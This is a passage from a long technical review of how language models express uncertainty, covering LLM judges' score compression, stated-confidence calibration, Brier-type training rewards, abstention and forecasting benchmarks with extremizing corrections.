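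GPT-5's errors on the clock drawings look more like a habit, or a misunderstanding of where one level ends and the next begins, than like uncertainty. A rater with no idea would probably choose 2 or 3. But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 63 drawings that it wrongly scored above 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 78 that it wrongly scored below 5. A drawing that nobody can recognize as a clock should also be fairly easy to score.

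Yu and colleagues' work on search results gives some support to the other explanation. They had models choose the more relevant of two passages, showed each pair in both orders, and counted contradictory choices as a tie. These ties made up 24 to 45 percent of the results and became more common as the passages got harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the models didn't know. Because the models had no option to declare a tie, this is evidence of unreliable choices, not of a preference for the middle.

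The token probabilities usually didn't reveal these contradictions. In about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 95 percent in both orders. A developer who used widely spread probabilities to find the cases a small judge can't assess would miss most of them.

A third possibility is Bayesian shrinkage, which would compress scores more when the judge has less information. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line lengths drifted toward the center of the range, as people's do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drift in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, though it accounted for only a minor part of their shared error. Both studies used quantities with a right answer, and neither shows that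 shrinkage explains how judges use a rating scale.

Researchers could test all three explanations by showing a judge the same clock drawings at increasing levels of blur. If middle scores mean "I don't know", clear drawings should get the full range of scores and badly blurred ones should get 2s and 3s. A habit would compress scores about equally for clear and blurred drawings. Shrinkage would compress them gradually as the blur increased. Adding "can't tell" as an answer would also help test the explanations.

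### Preference labels made by a judge

When an LLM judge supplies preference data, the developer must turn the judge's output into a label for each pair of responses. For the two responses in the five-point example, the label depends on which readout the developer uses.

| What the developer uses | Label |
|---|---|
| Most likely scores (4 and 4) | Tie |
| Average scores (3.95 and 3.30) | A wins |
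| All the probabilities | A wins with probability 0.69 |

The last label is how often A would win if one score were drawn at random from each response's probabilities, with a tie counted as half a win. A's score would be higher 52 percent of the time and equal 33 percent of the time, so the label is about 0.69.

The reward model then learns from these labels as it would from human ones. Compressing the scores without changing their order doesn't change which response wins. But if the judge gives a 4 both to responses that deserve a 4 and to responses that deserve a 5, real preferences become ties, and labeling those ties 0.5 trains the reward model to give the two responses closer rewards.

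Direct comparisons can also produce unnecessary ties. Judges often favor a response because of its position, so developers commonly ask twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead added the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on one test from 56.7 to 73.1 percent, because the model often gave the better response a higher probability in one order than it gave the worse response in the other.

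A language model judge's errors can do more damage than random guesses by human raters, which mostly weaken the signal. A judge with a systematic fault can make the same mistake thousands of times, and a reward model trained on its ratings will learn the mistake as if it were a preference.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes. In the study of numerical estimates, all 15 models guessed too high on average, so combining them did not reduce that bias. For ratings, Liu and colleagues combined six small judges, giving each a weight that depended on the response, and matched human rankings slightly better than the best single judge did. The average gain in rank correlation was 0.04.

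There is little direct evidence on whether training on a judge's probabilities produces a better model than training on its written verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi mention two earlier projects that trained models on the probabilities, but neither compared the two methods. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not compare them either, so the case for using the probabilities rests on their closer match to human preferences.

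## Tests of stated confidence in language models

People who guess at a factual question they can't answer may well say 50 percent when asked how likely the guess is to be right. Language models could have picked up the same habit from human writing, but the first large tests found many identical answers near the top of the scale instead.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, to answer questions on arithmetic, law, sports and other subjects and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the confidence levels they gave were multiples of five between 80 and 100 percent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence.

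The study used two measures that later studies also use. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This error fell from 52 percentage points for GPT-3 to 18 for GPT-4. *AUROC* is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. GPT-3 scored 0.51 and GPT-4 scored 0.63.

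A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so both measures matter. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing before answering one set of math problems, it solved 93.6 percent of them and stated 100 percent confidence for every answer. Its calibration error was therefore only 6.4 points.

### Newer models

Small open models still behave much as the 2023 models did. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer each of a large set of math questions ten times. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses had a stated confidence below 50, and confidence was high for wrong answers too. On science questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports no correlation between stated confidence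 and accuracy in models tuned to follow instructions, and a slight improvement in models trained to reason before answering.

The picture is more mixed for larger models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol put almost all of its answers between 90 and 100. In the easier of two conditions, its average confidence in that range was 98.5 percent and its accuracy 82.9 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. Its average confidence in the same range was 94.5 percent and its accuracy 94.8 percent, though accuracy fell to 88.9 percent when the evidence was buried. Overconfidence is therefore common but not universal. (On questions about future events, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) counts a single GPT-5.2 prediction below 50 percent.)

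None of these studies counts the answers at exactly 50. The usual test for a heap, which compares 50 with the numbers around it, would hardly work on language models because they use so few numbers. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models gave only 3 to 19 distinct values despite explicit instructions to use the full range from 0 to 100 and avoid round numbers. If a model never gives 49 or 51, even a few 50s will look like a heap. A better test would compare how often the model gives 50 on questions it can answer and on questions it can't.

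### Questions that nobody can look up

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included 50 questions designed to be unanswerable without having seen a particular object or event. One asks for the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. These were among 200 multiple-choice questions that 15 models answered three times, each time giving a probability that the answer was right.

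On the unanswerable questions, which had four options each, the models tended to state 25 percent confidence rather than 50, as the theory of equal shares predicts. This is also a reasonable answer. Unlike the woman asked about an unfamiliar disease, someone who guesses among four options knows she has about one chance in four of being right, even if she knows nothing else.

But the prompt had explained that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means guessing at random among the four options. The experiment shows that the models could often tell when they were guessing, but not which number they would have chosen without that explanation. A researcher could test this by removing the explanation and varying the number of options. If the models still answered 50 with three or four options, their answers would resemble the human "fifty-fifty".

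The models' stated confidence of 25 percent was also too low. They answered these questions correctly more often than that, in some cases far more often, while a human volunteer got 28 percent right. The answer options probably contained clues, which the models used to choose an answer without raising their stated confidence to match.

Over all 200 questions, the best models did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

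| Respondent | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 points | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 6.7 points | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points | 0.367 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all of its answers a probability either near 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. Its Brier score would have been better if it had said 50 percent every time. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and the more confident it was, the more often its answers were right.

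### Survey questions for people and models

Two studies put the same probability questions to people and models and got opposite results. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models judged how likely it was that the man in a scenario was the pilot. The models' answers were further from 50 percent than people's and varied much less. People's answers averaged about 78 percent, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. GPT-4o averaged 87 percent and Claude 93, with standard deviations of about 6 and 4 points.

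Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, did find middle answers. They used Qwen3-14B to predict how individual people over 50 had answered a European survey. In one version, they gave the model only seven facts about each person, such as age, country and income. In the other, they added the person's answers to about 175 other questions.

When the model had only the seven facts, its predictions of people's chances of living to a given age bunched around 30, 50 and 80. For the chance of working full-time after 63, people's real answers clustered near the bottom and top of the scale, while the model's predictions were mostly in the middle. When the model also saw the other answers, its predictions came much closer to the two clusters.

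The model was predicting someone else's answer, so these middle answers don't mean that it was unsure about its own beliefs. If half of a group says 0, the other half says 100, and nothing shows who said which, then 50 is the guess with the smallest average squared error, even though nobody said it. The seven facts were almost useless for the question about work, where the correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.08, compared with 0.28 when the model saw the other answers. Bayesian shrinkage predicts a pull toward the middle that weakens as information improves.

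Garzón and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. When they sorted people into low, middle and high groups by predicted answer, the real answers in the low and high groups averaged closer to the middle than when they sorted people by real answer. Any imperfect prediction would produce this pattern, for the same reason that random error can make one person look both timid and overconfident.

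The simulated respondents also hardly ever said "don't know", and the version with the fuller history never said it on a question about financial risk. A researcher who used such a model in place of a survey would lose the clearest sign that people have no opinion.

### Comparison with token probabilities

A model's token probabilities often contain information that is missing from its stated confidence. One way to extract this information is *P(True)*, in which the researcher asks the model whether its own answer is correct and reads the probability it assigns to "true". *Knowing Without Naming* compared P(True) with stated confidence in eight settings. P(True) separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, while stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.59. P(True) also took between 440 and 1,330 distinct values.

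Token probabilities don't always do better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the comparison depends on which prompt precedes the answer when the probabilities are calculated. They took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and calculated the average probability of the words in each answer twice. The first calculation put only the question before the answer, and the second used the full prompt that had produced it, which also asked the model to state its confidence.

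| Measure | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 43 points |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.57 | 31 points |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.76 | 31 points |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than one token measure and worse than the other. The average token probability also rose from 15 to 73 percent when the researchers used the full prompt. Kim and Kang recommend the full prompt when a model is judging its own answer, since that is the situation the model is in. On that basis, token probabilities rank answers slightly better than stated confidence, at least for small models. Xiong and colleagues also found a narrow gap in 2023, with an AUROC of 0.605 for methods that use internal information and 0.522 for those that don't.

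Written reasoning complicates the comparison, as it did with LLM judges, because it usually determines the answer before the model states it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured token probabilities after reasoning and found an AUROC of 0.72 but a calibration error of 36 points. Correct answers tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, so a developer could adjust the probabilities to match past accuracy, but they are unreliable without that adjustment.

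Kim and Kang also had the models state their confidence in answers that the researchers supplied. A correct answer got only 5.6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46 percent of pairs both got the same number. When the supplied answer belonged to a different question, the average confidence fell to 18 percent. The models can give low numbers when an answer is obviously wrong, but they have trouble telling plausible errors from correct answers. Kim and Kang also cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) for the finding that chat models state higher confidence in an answer when they produced it themselves than when a user proposed it.

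### Training against cautious wording

The preference data used in training may be part of the reason models rarely sound unsure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and cautious ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

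If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and cautious openings means raters would prefer the plain one 99.7 percent of the time. The human judgments behind the reward model were far less lopsided. Cautious phrases appeared in 4.47 percent of the responses that raters chose and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose cautious texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. The reward model's scores seem to exaggerate a mild preference, though the two tests are hard to compare because the model scored only a few words with no answer attached.

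Raters may reject cautious answers because those answers are wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues had nine chat models answer multiple-choice questions, cautious answers were right 32 percent of the time and confident ones 53 percent. If the preference data are similar, a rater who chose the better answer would reject cautious ones more often, even without disliking caution. Accuracy can't explain the reward model's scores, because the openings contained no answer that could be right or wrong.

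Zhou and colleagues found that models used cautious phrases more often than confident ones before they were trained on human preferences, and that later versions of the same models did the reverse. This supports their view that preference training discourages cautious wording. The finding doesn't cover stated numbers, which can be high even when the wording is cautious. The evidence on numbers is mixed. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight models before and after instruction tuning. Calibration got worse in five and better in three.

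### Does a Brier-type reward favor 50?

Developers also train models on questions with known answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly, because the number doesn't affect the reward. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the squared error of the stated confidence *q*:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

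Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so a model does best by reporting the true chance that its answer is right. The first term rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right. It also prevents a model from getting a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0 percent confidence, as it could if it were rewarded for calibration alone.

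Whether this reward favors 50 when the model knows nothing depends on how good a blind guess is.

| Question | Chance a blind guess is right | Best report | Reward for best report | Reward for saying 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four options | 25% | 25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Open question with 100 plausible answers | 1% | 1 | 0.0001 | −0.24 |

When a model has no idea of the answer, the reward favors 50 only on a yes-or-no question. On an open question, which is the usual kind in conversation, the model should give a number close to zero.

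A different uninformative answer can also get a good reward. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 50 percent chance on the rest. If it reports 90 and 50, its average reward is 0.53. If it can't distinguish the two kinds and always reports 70, its overall accuracy, its average reward is 0.49. The constant answer is perfectly calibrated and its reward is only 0.04 lower, so training may not improve on it.

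Damani and colleagues tested the reward on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 0.37 |
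| Brier-type reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Most of the gain is in calibration. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62 percent confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, so distinguishing good answers from bad ones improved the score only from there to 0.21. On six other sets of questions, the average calibration error fell from 46 to 21 points, which is still large.

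Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B on math questions. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly moved between a few confidence values it used often, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

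They attribute this to how the training works. The model learns only from numbers it tries, and the push toward any number is proportional to how often the model already says it. Suppose the right report is 50, but the model says 95 in 98 percent of its attempts and 50 in the other 2 percent. The push toward 50 is then about one-thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model said each number half the time. A model that almost never says 50 will therefore be slow to learn when to say it.

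This may be why the two experiments differ, since Damani and colleagues started from a model with no earlier chat training, while Wang and colleagues started from a finished reasoning model that already consistently stated high confidence. The missing paragraphs may also have been easier to spot than a mistake in a proof or calculation.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own score, which is 100 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80 and the wrong ones 30. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for every target. Across 16 sets of questions and five training methods, starting this way improved calibration and the separation of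 right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed about the same.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probability a model gives to each confidence level it could state, so the model also learns about levels it didn't state. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward for a right answer minus the Brier score, and also includes the confidence expressed during the reasoning.

### Declining to answer

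A model that doesn't know the answer could also abstain. Damani and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward gives abstaining and a wrong answer the same score, so even a wild guess has an expected score at least as high as abstaining. A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This cutoff is 50 percent when *k* is 1, 75 percent when *k* is 3 and 90 percent when *k* is 9.

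A model asked to answer only when its chance of being correct is above a cutoff can fail because it misjudges that chance or because it doesn't apply the cutoff. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a way to test for the second problem separately. The researchers show a model its own answer, tell it the probability that the answer is correct, and ask whether it would answer or abstain under a stated scoring rule. The probabilities run from 20 to 95 percent, with cutoffs of 50, 75 and 90 percent. A model that follows the rule should switch from abstaining to answering as the probability passes the cutoff, so abstaining doesn't by itself show that a model is following the rule.

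Abstaining is clearer than saying 50 percent, but it discards information. A model that abstains withholds both an answer with a 5 percent chance of being right and one with a 45 percent chance, although someone who can check answers might want to see the second. Giving each answer with a low stated confidence preserves that difference and lets each user choose a cutoff. For a user who can't check, abstaining is probably safer, since Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements about 90 percent of the time.

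A refusal doesn't always mean "I don't know". In ConfidenceBench, most refusals came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, 18.7 percent of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random guess with 25 percent confidence, which treats declining to answer as not knowing the answer. Giving models separate replies for "I don't know" and "I won't answer" would avoid this, much as giving human raters separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell" keeps those two judgments distinct.

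## Forecasting tournaments and backtests

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, so forecasting is a good way to test whether models answer too close to 50 percent. In a tournament, models predict events that haven't happened yet. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends, and let it search only for news published before the forecast date. Many backtests use ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of yes-or-no questions. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others are about published data such as share prices and temperatures.

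A model that knows little about an event should forecast near 50 percent. Researchers suspect that models stay too close to 50 percent even when they have good evidence. If so, events that a model puts at 70 percent will happen more than 70 percent of the time. There is reasonable evidence of this for some models from 2024 and 2025, but it is weaker than it first appears, and results from 2026 mostly point the other way.

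### Moderate forecasts from earlier models

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its forecasts were less accurate than the median human forecast and not significantly better than saying 50 percent every time. Schoenegger and Park considered whether a pull toward the midpoint explained these results, but their data did not support that explanation. Forecasts far from 50 percent can score just as badly. For example, someone who always says 10 or 90 percent and picks the correct side 70 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50.

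Models from 2024 gave many forecasts near 50 percent. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, put 100 ForecastBench questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models, none of which could search for news. The most common forecasts and the median forecast were close to 50 percent. With a plain prompt, the average forecast was 13.4 percentage points from 50 percent.

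They also tried 37 other prompts, some of which made the models bolder.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50 | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 13.4 points | |
| Warning about anchoring | 11.9 points | +0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 points | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The two prompts that moved forecasts furthest from 50 percent made them less accurate, and they were the only two with a reliable effect in the main analysis. If the models had been hedging, with forecasts closer to 50 percent than their information justified, moving the forecasts away from 50 should have improved accuracy. But the prompts may also have damaged the models' reasoning, so this is only modest evidence that they were not hedging.

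Many of the questions deserved an answer near 50. One asked whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on 15 December than on 8 December, which nobody can predict well a week ahead. Forecasts were closest to the middle on questions about weather, economic data and share prices. Murphy (2026) calculates in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that the answer to questions from these three sources has been yes 42, 56 and 58 percent of the time. A model with only these base rates to go on should answer near 50.

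One of the prompts told models not to forecast if they thought they couldn't, which roughly tests whether their middle answers meant "I don't know". According to Schoenegger and colleagues' figures, the models declined about 160 of 400 forecasts under this prompt. If they had mainly declined questions they would otherwise have answered with 50, the remaining forecasts should have averaged about 22 points from 50. They averaged 14.7 points from it, hardly more than with the plain prompt. The models apparently declined many questions they would have answered with a number other than 50, though the instruction could also have changed the forecasts they did give.

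#### Comparisons with people and markets

In Metaculus's contests between bots and professional forecasters in late 2024, the professionals gave more extreme forecasts than the bots and were more accurate. This doesn't show that the bots were hedging, because the professionals may have found better evidence through their research, which should move their forecasts further from 50 percent.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. It gives models news sources and current prices from the prediction market Kalshi, then asks them for probabilities. They report that models were more conservative than the market on most events. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely gave probabilities close to 100 percent, even when the market did.

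This result is hard to interpret because it covers only the outcomes that came true in a sample of 100 events. For example, if the market gave an outcome 30 percent and the model gave it 20, the model was lower than the market but further from 50. A pull toward the middle should make models lower than the market on likely outcomes and higher on unlikely ones. To check this, a researcher would also need to include the outcomes that didn't come true.

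The models' caution may also have been justified. On the full set of 1,367 events, the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight all had lower calibration errors than the market's 6.9 percentage points. GPT-5's error was 4.2 points, and its Brier score of 0.184 was about the same as the market's 0.187. OpenAI's o3 was the best calibrated of all 23 models. It often gave forecasts below 10 or above 90 percent and was almost always right when it did, though a different research team describes it as too cautious.

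### A correction that pushes forecasts outward

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system in which ten copies of o3 search the news independently and each make a forecast. Another copy looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. The system then applies a fixed formula that moves the result away from 50 percent.

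Moving forecasts outward by a fixed rule is called *extremizing*. The rule here is a simple form of *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the log odds of a forecast *p* by a coefficient *a* to get a new forecast *q*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Equivalently, it raises the odds to the power *a*. A forecast of 60 percent has odds of 1.5 to 1. If *a* is √3, or about 1.73, the odds become 1.5 to the power 1.73, or about 2.02 to 1, which is a forecast of 67 percent.

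| Original forecast | After scaling by √3 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 67 |
| 70 | 81 |
| 80 | 92 |
| 90 | 98 |
| 95 | 99.4 |

Forecasts below 50 move down by the same amounts, so 40 becomes 33. A forecast of exactly 50 doesn't move, because its log odds are zero. Platt scaling can therefore correct forecasts that lean too weakly in the right direction, but it can't improve an uninformative 50.

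The correction assumes that the forecaster is too timid. Changing a forecast from 70 to 81 percent lowers the average Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76 percent of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the forecaster was already calibrated, the change makes the score worse.

On one set of ForecastBench questions from July 2024, it clearly helped.

| Forecast | Brier score |
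|---|---|
| One run of o3 | 0.1182 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten runs, scaled by √3 | 0.1076 |

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.1110 on the same questions. The complete system scored 0.1076, not significantly different from theirs. Alur and colleagues took the coefficient, √3, from earlier theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid fitting it to the test questions. When they instead learned the coefficient from an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104, still better than the plain average.

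They conclude that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", and suspect that training on human preferences is the cause, though they didn't compare models before and after such training.

Their two examples of hedging are not very convincing. In one, o3 gave a 60 percent chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had found that it rises in about 61 percent of months, so 60 was a sensible forecast. In the other, o3 lowered its forecast that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the next month from 98 to 97 percent, explicitly "to hedge". Even if the right answer was above 99 percent, this worsened the Brier score by less than a thousandth of a point. The Paris Olympics were also about to start, which was a reason to allow for a new record.

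The superforecasters needed nearly the same correction. A coefficient of 1.72, almost exactly √3, would have given them the best score. If a gain from extremizing showed that a forecaster was habitually evasive, the best human forecasters would be habitually evasive too.

### Why averages are too moderate

The superforecasters' score came from the median of many people's forecasts, and o3's came from an average of ten runs. Combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50 even if each individual forecast is well calibrated. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

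Different forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and two analysts each see an independent clue that points the right way 70 percent of the time. An analyst whose clue points to yes says 70 percent and is perfectly calibrated. If both clues point to yes, the average forecast is still 70 percent. But the two clues together justify a forecast of 84 percent, because the odds from one clue are 7 to 3 and the odds from both are 49 to 9.

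| Clues pointing to yes | Forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 and 70 | 70 | 84% |
| One | 70 and 30 | 50 | 50% |
| Neither | 30 and 30 | 30 | 16% |

Each analyst is allowing for not knowing what the other knows, not hedging. The average keeps that allowance even after their evidence has been combined, and extremizing removes it. In this example, a coefficient of 2 would give exactly the right answers, and a coefficient of √3 would raise the 70 to 81.

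The other explanation is random error near the ends of the scale, which pulls the average of several people's forecasts toward the middle, just as it does one person's average answer. If three forecasters give an event odds of 3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 27 to 1, or 75, 90 and 96 percent, the average probability is 87 percent. The median and the forecast from averaging the log odds are both 90 percent.

Random error near the ends of the scale probably explains little of the gain for o3. If it were the main problem, the median of the ten runs should have scored much better than their average, but the median scored 0.1138 and the average 0.1140. Differences in evidence may explain more, since each copy of o3 chose its own searches and often found different things. But ten copies of one model share their training and many news stories, so they should have less separate evidence to combine than a crowd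 of people.

o3 may therefore still be hedging somewhat. The best coefficient for the complete system was 2.27, higher than the superforecasters' 1.72, although copies of one model should need less correction than different people. Alur and colleagues used the outcomes to find both values, so part of the difference could be chance. A clearer test is to extremize single forecasts, because averaging can't explain any improvement there.

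### The same correction on newer models

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the √3 correction to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web searches. The forecasts covered 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, and this time the correction made them worse.

| Forecast | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One run of GPT-5.1 | 0.1517 | |
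| One run, scaled by √3 | 0.1542 | +1.68% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.57% |

The researchers say in an appendix that they scaled an average of several runs. This contradicts the score they give for the uncorrected forecasts, 0.1517, which is the score of a single run, not the ten-run average.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.1's single forecasts were not far too moderate. If anything, the instructions encouraged caution, since they said that overconfidence would hurt the model's score. But Yuan and colleagues tried only one coefficient, and a gentler adjustment might have helped a little. They also used a different model, questions and search tool from the o3 study, so the two results don't show that newer models hedge less.

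The two results might not conflict. Single runs are noisy, and extremizing increases the noise. Suppose an event has a 77 percent chance of happening, and a model's forecast is 60 percent on half of its runs and 80 percent on the other half. The table shows the average squared distance of these forecasts from 77 percent, which is the part of the Brier score that a better forecast could remove.

| Forecasts | Before scaling | After scaling by √3 |
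|---|---|---|
| Single runs (60 or 80) | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Their average (70) | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The correction improves the average of the model's runs but makes the individual runs less accurate. It improves forecasts in the 60s but raises those in the 80s to 92 percent, well above the correct value.

GPT-5.1's runs were noisy enough for this to matter. Averaging *n* runs lowers the expected Brier score by the variance between runs multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*), so the drop from 0.1517 to 0.1417 implies that the runs had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around their own average. For o3, the same calculation gives about 7 points. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs for every question, so they could settle the matter by trying a range of coefficients on the single runs and on the averages, but they published neither set of results.

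Another of their results suggests that no simple formula would improve the forecasts much. Their main method trains a smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning on several related questions, and lowers the Brier score by 9.3 percent. When they hid the reasoning and left only the questions and the numbers, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent. The smaller model could still have learned to move timid forecasts further from 50 percent, but this evidently would have helped little.

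Murphy reports a similar result for combined forecasts. The system runs a model five times on each question and keeps a written summary of the evidence as it searches. Platt scaling with a coefficient learned from data did not clearly improve forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It slightly improved those from an older model, Kimi K2.5, and the gains were about twice as large when the model couldn't see the forecast of a prediction market or human crowd. A learned coefficient can move forecasts toward 50 percent or away from it, so a gain alone isn't evidence of hedging.

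The lack of a gain with Gemini is harder to explain by noise than the GPT-5.1 result, because averaging had already removed much of the noise. But Gemini usually saw the crowd's forecast before making its own, and a model that stays close to a well-calibrated crowd will look well calibrated too. Murphy also tested a rule that pulls forecasts toward 50 when the five runs disagree, without showing Gemini the crowd's forecast. The rule worked best with no pull at all, so the combined forecasts weren't noticeably too extreme either.

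#### Accuracy in 2026

The best systems are now accurate enough that severe hedging is unlikely. On 200 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites in late 2025, Murphy's system scored 83.8 on the Brier Index and the crowd's forecasts scored 81.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 50.) Two of the three rival systems in the comparison, which were at the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard in April 2026, also did not differ significantly from the crowd on the questions they answered.

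All of these systems could see the crowd's forecast, so they only had to avoid making it worse. The AIA Forecaster did less well on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, where its Brier score was 0.126 even after extremizing, compared with 0.111 for the market. It probably still trailed the market because it lacked information, which extremizing can't supply.

### Models that learn to say 0 and 1

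Developers can also train a model on real outcomes, so that it learns how extreme its forecasts should be. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the negative Brier score as the reward. Under one common training method, the model became very overconfident. It put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100 percent.

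One question asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model called this extremely unlikely and answered 0.000. On another question it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", but the chance that it was missing something should have kept its answer below 1.

The problem came from the training method, GRPO, rather than the reward itself. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. This division hides how bad a mistake was. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 0 and 10 percent.

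| Outcome | Reward for saying 0 | Reward for saying 10 | Advantage of 0 | Advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't happen (90%) | 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +2 |
| Happens (10%) | −1 | −0.81 | −0.19 | −2 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +1.6 |

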